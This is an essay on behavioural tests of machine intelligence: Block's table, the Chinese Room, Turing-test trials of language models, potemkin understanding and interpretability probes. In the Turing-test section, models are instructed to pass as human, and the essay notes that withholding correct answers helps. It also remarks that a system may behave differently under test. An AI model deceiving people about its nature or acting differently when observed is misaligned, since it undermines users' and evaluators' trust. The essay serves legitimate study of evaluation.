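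Block first removes the judge from the test, because a judge might identify an intelligent machine as a machine by its odd style, or be fooled by a mindless one. Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA, about two hundred lines long, imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words. If someone typed that her father was afraid of everybody, it might ask what else came to mind when she thought of her father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. To do without the judge, Block supposes, for the sake of argument, that one can say what makes a reply sensible without mentioning intelligence.

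His second change is to define conversational intelligence as the capacity, rather than the disposition, to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. Someone who has taken a vow of silence is not disposed to answer questions, but she still has the capacity to do so.

The usual objections to behaviourism do not refute this definition of intelligence. Paralysed people keep the capacity even though they can't use it, and so does an intelligent person who always pretends to be stupid. Chisholm and Geach pointed out that behaviour depends on both beliefs and desires. That explains why someone might not use the capacity, but not how she could have it without intelligence. Perfect actors, such as the super-super-spartans who hide their pain, don't refute the definition either. A person without pain can pretend to have it if she wants to badly enough, but it is hard to see how something without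 intelligence could pretend perfectly to be intelligent.

### How Block's machine works

Block answers with a machine that does exactly that. It is designed for conversations that last an hour and in which the judge speaks first:

1. List every exchange that people could type in an hour. The list is finite, because there are finitely many characters and people type at a limited speed.
2. Keep only the exchanges in which every second contribution is a sensible reply. If the judge asks for nonsense, nonsense counts as sensible.
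3. Store these conversations in the machine.
4. When the judge types a remark, have the machine find the stored conversations that begin with it, pick one at random and print the second line. When the judge replies, have it find the conversations that begin with those three lines, pick one and print the fourth, and so on.

The programmers will probably find it easier to write convincing replies if they imagine a particular person, and Block suggests his Aunt Bertha. They can also save space by storing a tree with only one reply to each remark the judge might make at each point. If the judge had only three possible remarks at each turn, a conversation with four turns would need 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 stored replies. The same method works for longer conversations, though each further turn more than triples the number of replies.

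The machine can reply sensibly to anything the judge types, so it is intelligent according to the improved definition. Yet it only matches strings of characters and copies out the next one. Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If he is right, being able to reply sensibly is not enough for intelligence, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it.

He calls this conclusion psychologism. He claims only that some ways of producing the right answers, such as looking them up, don't amount to intelligence. This doesn't imply that intelligent beings must all work as people do. Suppose we traded and exchanged films with Martians for years, and then psychologists found that their minds used quite different methods from ours. Block says it would be chauvinism to conclude that they weren't intelligent.

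The machine threatens the claim that behaviour settles attitudes only if it has the same profile as someone with attitudes. Block suggests that the programmers could use a complete psychological theory to work out and store exactly what Aunt Bertha would say. He extends the idea to a robot. An intelligent being could have eyes that sent its brain a series of pictures made of black and white dots, and there are only finitely many such series of a given length. The programmers could list them all, with the movements Aunt Bertha would make in response to each.

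The machine runs out of replies after an hour, but people can't go on talking for ever either, and the programmers could make the stored conversations as long as a human life. A behaviourist might say that people *could* continue indefinitely if their memories were unlimited and they never got bored or died. Block replies that this is a claim about how human mental mechanisms would work under other conditions, so it explains intelligence by what goes on inside.

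### A table too big for the universe

No one could build the machine. With an alphabet of 30 characters, there are 30⁵⁰⁰, or about 10⁷³⁹, strings of 500 characters. *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (McDermott, 2013) allows 95 characters, which gives about 10⁹⁸⁹ strings. Almost all of these are gibberish, but McDermott estimates that about 10³⁶⁷ remain if the judge must use mostly common words. The observable universe contains only about 2 × 10¹⁸⁵ cubes with sides of one Planck length, roughly 10⁻³⁵ metres.

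These are the numbers for a single remark. If the judge makes fifty remarks in an hour, the number of possible sequences is (10³⁶⁷)⁵⁰, or 10¹⁸³⁵⁰. (McDermott gives 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰, apparently a slip, but this doesn't affect his argument.)

Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot reply that Turing claimed only that any machine that does well in the actual world thinks. If tables of this size can't exist, they can't do well in any real test. The problem came up in the 1952 discussion, when Newman said that a computer could find the best move in chess by checking every possible game, if nobody minded waiting thousands of millions of years. Turing agreed that time was the real difficulty.

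This is a good defence of the test but not of the definition, since a perfectly reliable sign of intelligence need not be what intelligence consists in. Block has since accepted that his machine is only logically possible, but he had argued in 1981 that logical possibility was enough, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is. The claim that behaviour settles attitudes covers all possible agents, so a machine too large to be physically possible can be a counterexample to it too.

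The computer scientist Stuart Shieber has argued that a machine of bounded size that passes the Turing test cannot be a table of stored replies. If the judge chooses at random among just 10,000 natural remarks at each turn, there are 10²⁰⁰ possible conversations after fifty turns. A table as large as the universe, with a reply in every one of those tiny cubes, would have a final reply for at most about two in every 10¹⁵ of these conversations, so it would almost certainly fail. A machine that keeps giving sensible replies must therefore work them out from something much smaller than a list of conversations. Language models, which judges have sometimes taken for people in short tests, are tiny compared with such a table.

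The argument depends on the judge being unpredictable, since a small table could answer someone who always asked the same questions. It also rules out only one mindless method. Block describes a computer that simulates a person by calculating the movements of all the particles in her body. It needs no list of conversations because it repeatedly solves the same equations. He thinks it would calculate what she would say without thinking her thoughts, though he admits he hasn't fully argued for this. His example is less convincing than the table, since the simulated particles would interact in as complicated a way as those in her brain.

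A behaviourist might add to the definition a condition that the replies must not require resources that grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. According to Block, Dennett accepted this amendment. But the condition restricts how an agent produces its answers, so adding it gives up the idea that behaviour alone is enough for intelligence. Block adds that the condition is hard to state. If it forbids exponential growth altogether, it may exclude people, whose brains may only delay that growth. If delaying it for long enough is acceptable, a cleverly shortened table might meet the condition in a short test.

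### Whose intelligence the answers show

Block says that all the intelligence his lookup-table machine displays belongs to its programmers. If it produces a clever pun, some programmer thought of that pun for that conversation. Block doesn't rely on the old complaint that computers can only do what people tell them to do, which is a poor one, since a chess program can find a winning move that its programmer would never have seen. He thinks people could build an intelligent machine by giving it general ways of learning and solving problems, and its intelligence would then be its own, just as a child's is not her parents'.

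He compares the table with a man who plays two grandmasters at once. The man uses each grandmaster's moves against the other, so the grandmasters are in effect playing each other. His moves are brilliant, but they are not evidence of his own ability. The table also resembles a two-way radio that relays answers from someone in another room, except that the programmers, who supply the table's answers, never hear the questions.

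Block says in a footnote that the table would be just as unintelligent if it had come into existence by accident, like Swampman, with no programmers whose intelligence it could display, because its processing would be just as simple. So on his view the table's lack of intelligence doesn't depend on other people having written its replies, though the comparison with the radio may suggest that it does. His argument depends on the idea that intelligence requires processing with a certain richness. He doesn't say what that richness is, beyond suggesting that it may involve general principles of learning and problem-solving. But he points out that one can refute a definition of life without having a better one, by showing that it counts paper clips as alive.

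In one of McDermott's examples, the judge says that his name is Pradeep and that he will ask about it later. An ordinary program stores the name in one place and uses it whenever needed. The table instead has a separate set of conversations for each name the judge might have given, such as Pradeep or Michio. When the table later prints "Pradeep", it isn't drawing on anything that also helps it answer other questions about him. A functionalist can therefore deny that the table remembers his name, because memory is supposed to be a state that combines with many other states to produce many different effects. Interpretivists who consider only the behavioural profile have no such reason to deny this, and must say that the table remembers the name if Aunt Bertha does.

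### Whether the table could be a mind in another form

McDermott thinks people find the table stupid partly because they picture someone looking things up in a book. A person who can find a square root only by consulting a list doesn't fully understand square roots. But the part of the machine that searches the table is only one component, and we don't conclude that a person lacks understanding just because one part of her brain lacks it.

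McDermott also asks where the table would come from. He imagines an actor who pretends to be Aunt Bertha and answers the judge directly. That would be cheating, since the judge would be talking to the actor. Suppose instead that a huge crowd of actors records replies to everything the judge might say next, and the machine plays the right one. The judge is still talking to the actors, with a short delay. The crowd could stay two remarks ahead, then three, and finally record the whole hour in advance. McDermott sees no point at which the recordings stop passing on the actors' thoughts. He excludes any table that actors or writers have made this way, because a contestant must not merely transmit other people's intelligence.

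In his view there is a better way to make one. Suppose, as many cognitive scientists hope, that a computer program could accurately model Aunt Bertha's mind, leaving aside whether it would have conscious experiences. Programmers often use software called an optimising compiler, which rewrites a program to run faster without changing what it does. McDermott shows that a similar series of changes would turn the model into Block's table:

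- The model repeatedly reads a remark, reacts to it and updates its beliefs. Because the test lasts only an hour, one can write out each repetition separately.
- After each point where the model reads a remark, one adds a branch for every remark the judge could type.
- Within a branch, the remark and the model's current beliefs are both known, so one can work out the reply in advance and store it.
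- Once every branch has its reply, the program no longer needs a record of its beliefs, and what remains is equivalent to the table.

None of these changes affects the program's answers. McDermott finds no plausible point at which the program stops being intelligent, and concludes that if the original model has mental states, the table has them too.

One reply is that a gradual change can still make a difference. A heap of sand stops being a heap if you remove enough grains, even though removing a single grain never turns it into something else. Each branch McDermott fills in leaves the program a little less work to do during the conversation, and by the end it has almost none.

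Working out the replies in advance is also a problem. To find what Aunt Bertha would say in a given branch, someone has to run the model's reaction to the judge's remark. If the model thinks when it reacts during a conversation, it presumably also thinks when it reacts in the same way beforehand. The table would then record the model's past thoughts, and McDermott excluded a table made by actors for just this reason. He calls the rewriting process mindless, but it includes everything the model does when it reacts.

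His analysis does show that a diagram of a program's possible conversations can't establish that the program is unintelligent. A program that runs for an hour can go through only finitely many states, so one can draw them as an enormous tree. But the tree doesn't show how the program gets from one state to the next. A label that distinguishes 10¹⁸³⁵⁰ states needs only about 61,000 bits, less than 8 kilobytes, and those bits might encode beliefs that the program uses to work out its replies. Block's objection applies only if the program looks up a prewritten reply each time.

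### The Chinese Room

In 1980, John Searle described the Chinese Room, another case of good answers without understanding. He imagines sitting in a room with a book of rules in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he uses the rules to work out which Chinese symbols to pass back. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Since a computer also manipulates symbols according to rules, Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding what the symbols mean.

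If Searle's argument is right, it applies to every program, however it works. Block objects only to certain kinds of processing. He thinks a system that manipulates symbols can be intelligent if the causal relations among its states are like those among ours. McDermott thinks Searle treats one part of a system as if it were the whole, the same mistake people make when they picture someone searching the table. Searle's defenders can reply that nothing else in the room seems to connect the symbols with what they mean, which again raises the question of how words come to refer to things.

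### Merging states that behave alike

Block's machine and a thinking speaker give the same answers but have different internal states. Malicki (2021), in *A Formal Analysis of the Concept of Behavioral Individuation of Mental States*, proves a result about which internal differences do not affect behaviour in Turing machines. These are idealised computers with finitely many internal states and a head that moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time.

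Two states of a machine are behaviourally equivalent, in his sense, if starting the machine in either one leads to the same sequence of tape contents and head positions, whatever is on the tape at the start. A state is behaviourally individuated if no other state of the same machine is equivalent to it. The theorem is that for every Turing machine T, there is a machine T′ whose states are all behaviourally individuated and which behaves just as T does when each starts in its initial state.

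The proof gives a method for finding T′. Each step takes two equivalent states, p and q, where q isn't the initial state, and redirects a transition that leads to q so that it leads to p. If no transition leads to q any more, the step also deletes q. Malicki shows that each step preserves the machine's behaviour and that the process ends if it takes the pairs in a suitable order.

In the modulo-4 counter, the method replaces the transition from 2 to 3 with one from 2 to 1 and deletes state 3. It then replaces the transition from 1 to 2 with one from 1 to 0 and deletes state 2, which leaves the two-state toggle.

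Machine functionalists, following an early proposal of Putnam's, identify mental states with the internal states of a Turing machine. Putnam hoped this would describe the mind without reducing it to behaviour. Malicki argues that the theorem undermines this hope. If T correctly predicts what a person does, so does T′, and behaviour alone can distinguish all the states of T′. He concludes that within machine functionalism alone, mental states can be reduced to behavioural ones. A functionalist who says the person is really T, with its extra states, needs a further argument.

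The theorem shows that one can remove certain states without changing the behaviour, but not that T and T′ have the same mental states. Behaviourists and functionalists disagree about whether anything mental disappears with the removed states. If the counter's extra states amounted to a memory of how many ticks it had received, the toggle would lack that memory. Malicki accepts that T may be the correct model, but argues that nobody could know this without an independent theory of mind.

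The theorem doesn't show that Block's machine thinks, either. Malicki counts everything on the tape as behaviour, including any rough work the machine does before it gives an answer. A program that works out a reply will usually leave different marks on the tape from one that looks it up. So the two programs can give the same answers without being equivalent in his sense, and a functionalist can accept the theorem and still say that only the program that works out its replies thinks.

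Distinguishing every state of a machine also does not separate the attitudes within a state. Suppose people were Turing machines, and Gene expects rain and enjoys getting wet. His state would include his belief, his desire and everything else in his mind. A complete account of what he would do might distinguish that state from all the others, but we would still need to know which part of it was the belief that it will rain.

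## What behavioural tests show about understanding in AI systems

Philosophers can suppose that they know everything an agent would do, but someone who tests a language model has only its answers to some questions. She may want to use them to judge whether the model understands contract law or what a character in a story believes. The usual method is to give the model an exam that people take and draw the same conclusion one would draw about a person who did equally well.

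### From a good result to understanding

The reasoning behind such a test has two premises:

1. People who pass this test usually understand the subject.
2. The system passes the test.
3. Therefore the system probably understands the subject.

An AI system isn't a person, so passing a behavioural test shows that it understands only if a system without understanding would fail in the way that people without understanding do. Most of the disagreement about these tests is about whether this is true.

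Suppose that 95 per cent of students who understand contract law pass an exam in it, and 5 per cent of those who don't. If a teacher thinks a student is as likely to understand it as not, she should be 95 per cent sure that he does once he passes. Now suppose that 95 per cent of machines that understand contract law would pass, but so would 80 per cent of those that don't, perhaps because they have stored many old exams. If the teacher starts out equally unsure about a machine, she should be only about 54 per cent sure that it understands once it passes, since 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 0.54.

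Rapaport (2026) points out in *Has AI Succeeded?* that Turing compared a version of his imitation game to an oral exam, which shows whether someone really understands a subject or has learnt it "parrot fashion". The examiner can follow up a suspiciously smooth answer with a question the student hasn't prepared for.

### Language models in Turing's game

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran the game with 126 undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. An interrogator exchanged typed messages with a person and an AI system at the same time, for up to five minutes, and then chose which was the person. The system passed if interrogators picked out the person no more often than they would by guessing. (People often quote five minutes and 70 per cent as Turing's pass mark, but *Who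 are you?* (2026) notes that these figures come from his prediction about machines around the year 2000.)

Jones and Bergen told every language model to convince the interrogator that it was human, and gave it some background information, such as recent news. They also gave some models the persona of an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. They included Weizenbaum's ELIZA to check that interrogators could recognise a weak imitation. They later ran fifteen-minute games with 205 other people, using GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5.

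| System | Persona | Minutes | How often interrogators took it for the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | yes | 5 | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 | yes | 5 | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 | no | 5 | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | no | 5 | 36% |
| ELIZA | no | 5 | 23% |
| GPT-4o | no | 5 | 21% |
| GPT-5 | yes | 15 | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 | yes | 15 | 56% |
| ELIZA | no | 15 | 17% |

When GPT-4.5 was told to adopt a persona, interrogators judged it human more often than the real people it competed against. This is good evidence that it could pass for a person in a short chat, but much weaker evidence that it understood the conversation. Its score doubled when its instructions described a shy young person who uses slang, and that description is very unlikely to have doubled its understanding. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, although GPT-4o can summarise a contract and ELIZA can't. Some interrogators judged ELIZA human because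 they didn't think an AI would be so rude.

Interrogators also asked few questions that would reveal understanding. They made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. When they explained their choices, they most often mentioned style, such as a typing mistake. They chose most accurately when they relied on how a witness handled questions, or on the witness's ignorance of something any AI should know. A system could therefore do better in the test by withholding correct answers.

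Jones and Bergen reply that tricks of style can't fully explain the results, because a system that passes has to seem more human than half of its human rivals. But people don't show much understanding in five minutes of small talk, so a system can match them without showing much either. Jones and Bergen suggest that the test measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a person. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the models won by making the kinds of mistakes people make.

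A newer experiment used a language that is less common in training data. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, predicted that Finnish judges would recognise ChatGPT 5.2. They had the model write its own instructions, so that its success would depend less on their own skill at writing them. Games lasted 30 to 100 minutes. Of the 36 judges, 17 identified the person correctly, 16 chose the model, and 3 were too uncertain to count either way. The researchers' score is (17 − 16) / 36, or about 0.03. Guessing would give 0, and 1 would mean that every judge was right.

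The score is imprecise because there were so few games. The results are compatible with a true score as high as 0.36, which would mean judges were right about twice as often as they were wrong. Judges scored worst (−0.35) when they relied on language, because many took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author. They scored better (0.29) when they looked for the known strengths and limitations of language models.

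Segersven and Henttonen think the test shows whether a system can pass as a member of a particular community, and that critics who call this mere mimicry underrate how much competence it takes. They cite a test among rock climbers in which a model knew the facts and the slang but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. So whether a model passes depends partly on which community questions it.

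A system that fools human judges for fifteen minutes may still behave differently from a person. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people who read online group discussions picked out the human one 61 per cent of the time, so they could detect some difference, but not reliably. Other judges may detect more. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) gives language models 557 pairs of Jones and Bergen's conversations to judge, and *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) claims that leading models can tell from a single text whether a person or an AI wrote it.

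### Models that define a concept and misapply it

Exams test understanding more directly than small talk does. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues explain why exams work for people. People misunderstand a concept in only a few of the countless possible ways. For example, someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables, rather than five, seven and five, will get all her haikus wrong in the same way. So a few well-chosen questions can rule out every mistake that people actually make.

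Formally, they treat an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels each relevant example 1 if it is valid and 0 if it isn't. The correct interpretation is f\*, and F is the set of interpretations that people might have. A keystone is a minimal set of questions such that the only f in F that agrees with f\* on all of them is f\* itself. A system has "potemkin understanding" if it answers the keystone questions correctly but its interpretation isn't f\*. The name comes from Potemkin villages, façades with nothing behind them.

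Suppose, for simplicity, that any poem with lines of five, seven and five syllables is a haiku, and that people misunderstand this in only two ways. The table shows which poems count as haikus under each interpretation.

| Poem | Correct | "Lines of 5, 8 and 5" | "Any three lines" | A machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-7-5, about a pond | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 5-8-5, about a pond | no | yes | yes | no |
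| 5-7-5, about a railway station | yes | no | yes | no |

The 5-8-5 poem is a keystone on its own, because only a person with the correct interpretation will reject it. The machine also rejects it, but then rejects a valid haiku about a railway station. No person in the example would make that mistake, so the examiner had no reason to test for it.

Keystone questions are valid tests for language models if the models' possible interpretations are the same as people's, or if every mistaken interpretation a model might have would lead it to answer at least one keystone question wrongly. Kripke's sceptic pointed out that any finite set of sums fits both "plus" and some other rule, such as "quus". Teachers can ignore this because they know from experience that pupils don't follow rules like quus, but they have no such experience with language models.

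Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, could define and use 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models gave a correct definition 94.2 per cent of the time. After a correct definition, they still failed at producing an example 40 per cent of the time, and at editing one so that it did or didn't fit the concept 40 per cent of the time. They also misclassified about 27 per cent of examples, where guessing would have misclassified half. (The published figure is 0.55 because the researchers doubled the error rate so that 1 would mean guessing.) GPT-4o, for example, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, failed to write lines that rhymed, and then correctly classified them as not rhyming.

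The models' answers were also inconsistent. The researchers asked a model for an example or a non-example of a concept, then showed it the result in a separate query and asked whether it was an example of the concept. On average, the second answer contradicted the first about 11 per cent of the time. The rate was 32 per cent for GPT-4o but under 2 per cent for o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering.

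In another test, a model that had answered an exam question correctly had to write related questions, answer them and grade the answers. After correctly answering a question about second cousins, one model considered a case in which one person's father's grandfather was the brother of another person's mother's grandfather. It correctly called the two people third cousins, but did not agree with that answer when grading it. A wrong answer or a wrong grade reveals an error, so the researchers say that this method gives a lower bound on misunderstanding. That holds only if every error comes from misunderstanding rather than a slip.

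A definition may also not be a keystone for people, since students often memorise definitions they can't apply. If so, the models' failures are more like ours than the argument allows. The researchers added classification questions to the keystone, but found that models which passed this harder test were only slightly more likely to answer all ten further questions correctly. That is a strict standard, since a model that was right nine times in ten would get all ten right only about 35 per cent of the time. To show that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make the same mistakes, the researchers give examples of the models' errors rather than people's scores. Some of the tasks also required judgement, such as deciding whether a Reddit post showed a particular bias.

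These models are now old, so their error rates are weak evidence about current ones. But when a current model defines a concept well, we still can't conclude that it can apply the concept, unless someone has checked that the two abilities go together in models as they usually do in people.

### What a friend would think is in the box

Psychologists test whether children can work out what other people believe, an ability they call theory of mind. In one well-known test, a child finds out that a Smarties box contains a pencil. The experimenter then asks what a friend who hasn't seen inside would think it contains. The right answer is "Smarties", and a child who says "a pencil" hasn't separated the friend's belief from her own.

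Language models may have been trained on many descriptions of this test, so they could give the right answer from memory. An experimenter can check for this by making the box in the story transparent. The friend can then see the pencil, so the right answer changes although most of the words stay the same. In 2023, Tomer Ullman gave GPT-3.5 a similar story about a transparent bag of popcorn with "chocolate" on the label. The model predicted that someone who looked at the bag and read the label would believe it was full of chocolate.

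This suggests that GPT-3.5 was following the usual pattern of such stories rather than working out what the person could see. It doesn't show that the model never worked out what anyone believed, because people also miss small changes to familiar material. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people say two, even though they know it was Noah's ark. A better test would vary what the character can see in many stories and check whether the answers change when they should. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so its mistake illustrates the method but isn't evidence about today's models.

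van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, raise a difficulty that would remain even if a model handled every change correctly. The test is hard for a child because she knows about the pencil and has to set that knowledge aside. It is much less clear that a model has a belief of its own to set aside, so the same correct answer may not show the same ability. They also point out that psychologists can separate language from thought in some people. People with aphasia, who have lost much of their language, may still compose music or solve logic puzzles. A text-only model can show its reasoning only through language, so a wrong answer may come from how it handled the wording.

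One failure doesn't show that an ability is missing. Van Dijk and colleagues recommend asking a question in several wordings and running the model several times on each. They also think testers should stop treating thought as all or nothing, since a person who excels at logic may still be bad at recognising what others intend.

### The objection from imitation

Language models learn from text written by people who mostly understood what they were writing about, and training makes a model better at continuing such text as a person would. One can object that a model will therefore learn to show the signs of understanding whether or not it understands. On this view, a model's fluent explanations are like a hoverfly's stripes. A wasp's stripes are good evidence that it can sting, but hoverflies, which have no sting, have similar stripes because their ancestors survived when birds mistook them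 for wasps.

In the contract law example, imitation increases the share of machines without understanding that would pass. If that share reached 95 per cent, the same as for machines that do understand, a pass would leave the teacher as unsure as she was before. So even in its strongest form, the objection shows only that models' answers are no evidence either way, not that models lack understanding.

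Some signs of understanding are also much easier to copy than others. A model can learn to write "Oh, now I see!" from people who wrote it, without understanding anything. Adding thirty-digit numbers can't be learned by copying sums, because there are about 10⁶⁰ pairs of such numbers and nearly all of them have never appeared in any text. A model that consistently gets these sums right needs some general method, so it is not merely imitating people who can add.

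A pocket calculator has a general method for arithmetic, but few people would say that it understands arithmetic. It can't explain why we carry a digit, find the mistake in a child's homework or notice that a bill is wrong. A model that did all this with new examples would have more in common with someone who understands arithmetic. The new examples must differ from old ones in more than the names, because a model may have learned the usual pattern of a whole family of exam questions. Mancoridis and colleagues took some of the poems they used from competitions held after the models' training data ended, so the models can't have memorised those poems, though they may have memorised similar ones.

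Another reply is that the same doubt applies to people. Children repeat "seven eights are fifty-six" before they know what it means, and they learn most of their language from others, yet we still treat what they later say as evidence of what they understand. But with people we have evidence besides their answers. They have brains like ours and learned in similar ways, and each of us knows from experience that giving such answers usually goes with understanding. Language models have a different structure and learned from far more text than anyone could read. So it is reasonable to start out less confident about a model than about a person and to demand harder tests, though passing them may still be evidence of understanding.

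Imitation can also produce failures. A model playing a shy young person may get an algebra question wrong because the character would, even if it answers the same question correctly without the persona. Before concluding that a model can't do something, a tester should ask again with instructions that don't encourage it to seem ignorant.

### Those who attribute understanding and those who deny it

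Rapaport counts the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever among those who infer that language models show signs of intelligence. Cappelen and Dever start from ordinary descriptions of what models do, such as answering questions and making suggestions. They argue that answering a question normally involves knowing something, and that knowing something involves believing it. They don't think the details of how a model computes its output can defeat this reasoning, since one could also describe a person's brain as nothing but cells that pass signals to one another.

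A critic can reject the starting point, because a railway timetable also answers the question of when the next train leaves, but it doesn't know anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who think that readers only pretend a competent speaker produced a model's words, would presumably say that a model "answers questions" only in this sense. Cappelen and Dever could reply that a timetable can't answer follow-up questions, whereas a model can explain the delay, suggest another route and correct itself when it has misread the date. This makes the comparison less convincing, though Searle would say that he could do the same in his room without understanding a word.

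van Dijk and colleagues defend a view based on the usefulness of attributing understanding. They discuss Murray Shanahan's claim that when we ask a model for the capital of the Netherlands, we are really asking which word is likely to come next, given the patterns in its training text. They accept that models learn by predicting words but deny that this limits what they can learn, since a model may come to represent grammar and relations between concepts because doing so improves its predictions. They don't conclude that models "really" understand. In their view, we attribute understanding to people because it lets us predict what they will do without tracing what happens in their brains. We may treat models in the same way when it is equally useful. This is close to Dennett's interpretivism.

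The potemkin results matter on this view too. If a model defines a sonnet and we say it understands sonnets, we will expect it to recognise and write them. Expectations like these were wrong at least a quarter of the time for the 2025 models. Attributing understanding to those models was therefore less useful than attributing it to most people, whatever one thinks understanding is.

Rapaport thinks that language models may not be intelligent, but agrees with Turing that this matters less than whether we take them to be. He regards Turing's test as a way of judging intelligence rather than a proof of it, so the verdict depends on the judge. Following Dennett, he distinguishes friendly conversation from aggressive probing. An ordinary user who chats pleasantly with a model may treat it as intelligent, while an expert who looks for its weaknesses may not. He adds that there is no single Turing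 test, so we should ask whether a system consistently passes many of them with many judges. He also says that passing does not make a system trustworthy. Someone who accepts the AI summary at the top of her search results is treating it like an expert's reply, but the summary may be wrong.

Some critics deny that models understand, while others deny only that existing tests show it. Searle's argument supports the stronger claim, and no improvement in a model's answers would change his mind. Mancoridis and colleagues argue mainly for the weaker one, that success in exams designed for people doesn't show that a model has the concepts being tested. They could accept that a future model had those concepts if it made only mistakes that people who understand them also make.

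### Which doubts more testing can remove

No test could detect an attitude that never affects behaviour, but few attitudes are plausibly like that, since even beliefs about tropes affect what people say. Understanding what a haiku is certainly affects behaviour. Someone who misunderstands the concept will misclassify some possible poem, and by definition so will a system with potemkin understanding. The railway station poem shows that the machine's behavioural profile differs from that of someone with the correct interpretation, although the keystone question did not reveal the difference.

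Most arguments about what language models understand are disagreements about how a model that has answered some questions well would answer others. Further behaviour may settle these disagreements even though the behaviour seen so far doesn't. The most useful tests are those for which the rival explanations predict different answers, as Bennett recommended for animals. In the transparent-bag test, for example, a model that tracks what people can see should answer differently from one that follows the usual story.

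Testers can also restart a language model from a saved copy as often as they like, which they can't do with a person. Moore's experimenter had only one chance to question a machine in its starting state, but a tester can return a model to the same state and ask a different question each time. She can also ask the same question a thousand times without earlier trials affecting later ones. Because a model's answers are usually partly random, she needs this repetition to learn how often it would give each one.

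A tester can't ask every possible question, and a system may behave differently under test than elsewhere. Testing therefore gives her strong evidence about the system's behavioural profile but never reveals all of it. It can also make some explanations of the system's success very unlikely, such as the explanation that it uses a table of stored replies like Block's.

If someone says that a model doesn't understand haikus, a tester can ask her which poem it would get wrong. If she describes one, the tester can try it. If she says that the model would get every poem right, and would explain and defend its answers as well as any poet, she isn't predicting any failure in its behaviour. Her objection must be to how the model produces its answers, or to what connects its words with poems.

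## What evidence from inside a system adds

Someone may grant that a model would get every answer right and still deny that it understands. If she objects to how the model produces its answers, researchers can examine that process. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them in a series of steps called layers. Other numbers, called weights, control each step, and training sets their values. People with full access to a model can read all these numbers, change some of them and run the model again, which nobody can do with a human brain. But the numbers aren't labelled, so to find a belief among them, researchers need a method and a reason to think that what it finds is a belief.

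### Logging what a system believes and wants

Mechanistic interpretability research explains what AI systems do in terms of their internal mechanisms. Much of it looks for concepts, but Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that we need more than concepts. A system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active may be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". If it is representing an earthquake, we also need to know whether it believes that one has happened or wants one to happen.

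Chalmers therefore proposes propositional interpretability, which means working out a system's attitudes to propositions from its mechanisms and behaviour. His long-term aim is "thought logging", in which a second system would use facts about the first one's algorithm, and perhaps about its surroundings, to list its attitudes as they changed. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, then 80 per cent confidence that moving the queen to f8 will win, then the goal of making that move. No log could be complete, because anything that believes P arguably also believes "P or Q" for every Q. The log would have to include only active or important attitudes.

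The idea of using evidence from inside a system goes back to a problem that David Lewis set in 1974. The task was to work out what a man called Karl believes and desires, and what his words mean, from all the physical facts about him, including those about what happens inside him. Davidson's interpreter had only facts about behaviour, so Lewis's interpreter might find differences between two agents that Davidson's could not.

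Either interpreter also needs a theory of what makes a state about one thing rather than another. Chalmers finds two kinds of principle in most such theories. On information principles, a state represents cats if it reliably occurs when cats are present. On use principles, it represents cats if it leads to further processing and behaviour directed at cats. Information principles work well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy. Use principles often leave several interpretations open. Many theories now combine the two for these reasons, but none is complete.

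Chalmers avoids the question of whether AI systems have minds by allowing "generalised" attitudes. Even a thermostat can have these, since it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims for 70. Researchers can then log a system's attitudes without first deciding whether it has a mind, but Searle could accept every entry in the log and still deny that the system understood anything.

### Probes and other ways of looking

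A probe is a small program, separate from the model, that researchers use to try to infer what the model represents from its activations. Suppose researchers give a model a thousand sentences, half of them true, and record its activations after each one. They then adjust the probe until it can sort the true sentences from the false using the activations alone. The simplest kind of probe treats each set of activations as a point in space and looks for a direction along which the true sentences lie further than the false ones. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, compare this to telling from a brain scan whether someone believes the claim she is thinking about. They think researchers have to look inside the model because Ramsey's method of measuring belief by offering bets doesn't suit language models, which can't collect their winnings and may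 not care about money.

Chalmers gives the example of a network that learned to play the board game Othello. Researchers used probes to work out from its activations which pieces were on which squares. The activations might merely have correlated with the board, so researchers changed those for a black piece on a square into those for a white one. The network then made moves that suited a white piece, which suggests that it was using the information.

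To train a probe like this, researchers must already know which propositions are true, and they need a separate probe for each proposition. It also isn't obvious how to make a probe for goals. A more flexible method finds names and countries separately and then matches them. It can show that Greg lives in Italy, for example, but it works only within a small artificial world.

Chalmers reviews three other methods, none of which yet provides a thought log:

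- Causal tracing finds the activations that matter most to a particular answer. Researchers corrupt a model's activations for "the Eiffel Tower", so that it no longer says the tower is in Paris, and then see which activations they must restore to get the answer back. By altering the layer that they found this way, they made a model say that the tower was in Rome and advise people to fly there to see it. But it still didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", so they had hardly given it an ordinary belief that the tower was in Rome.
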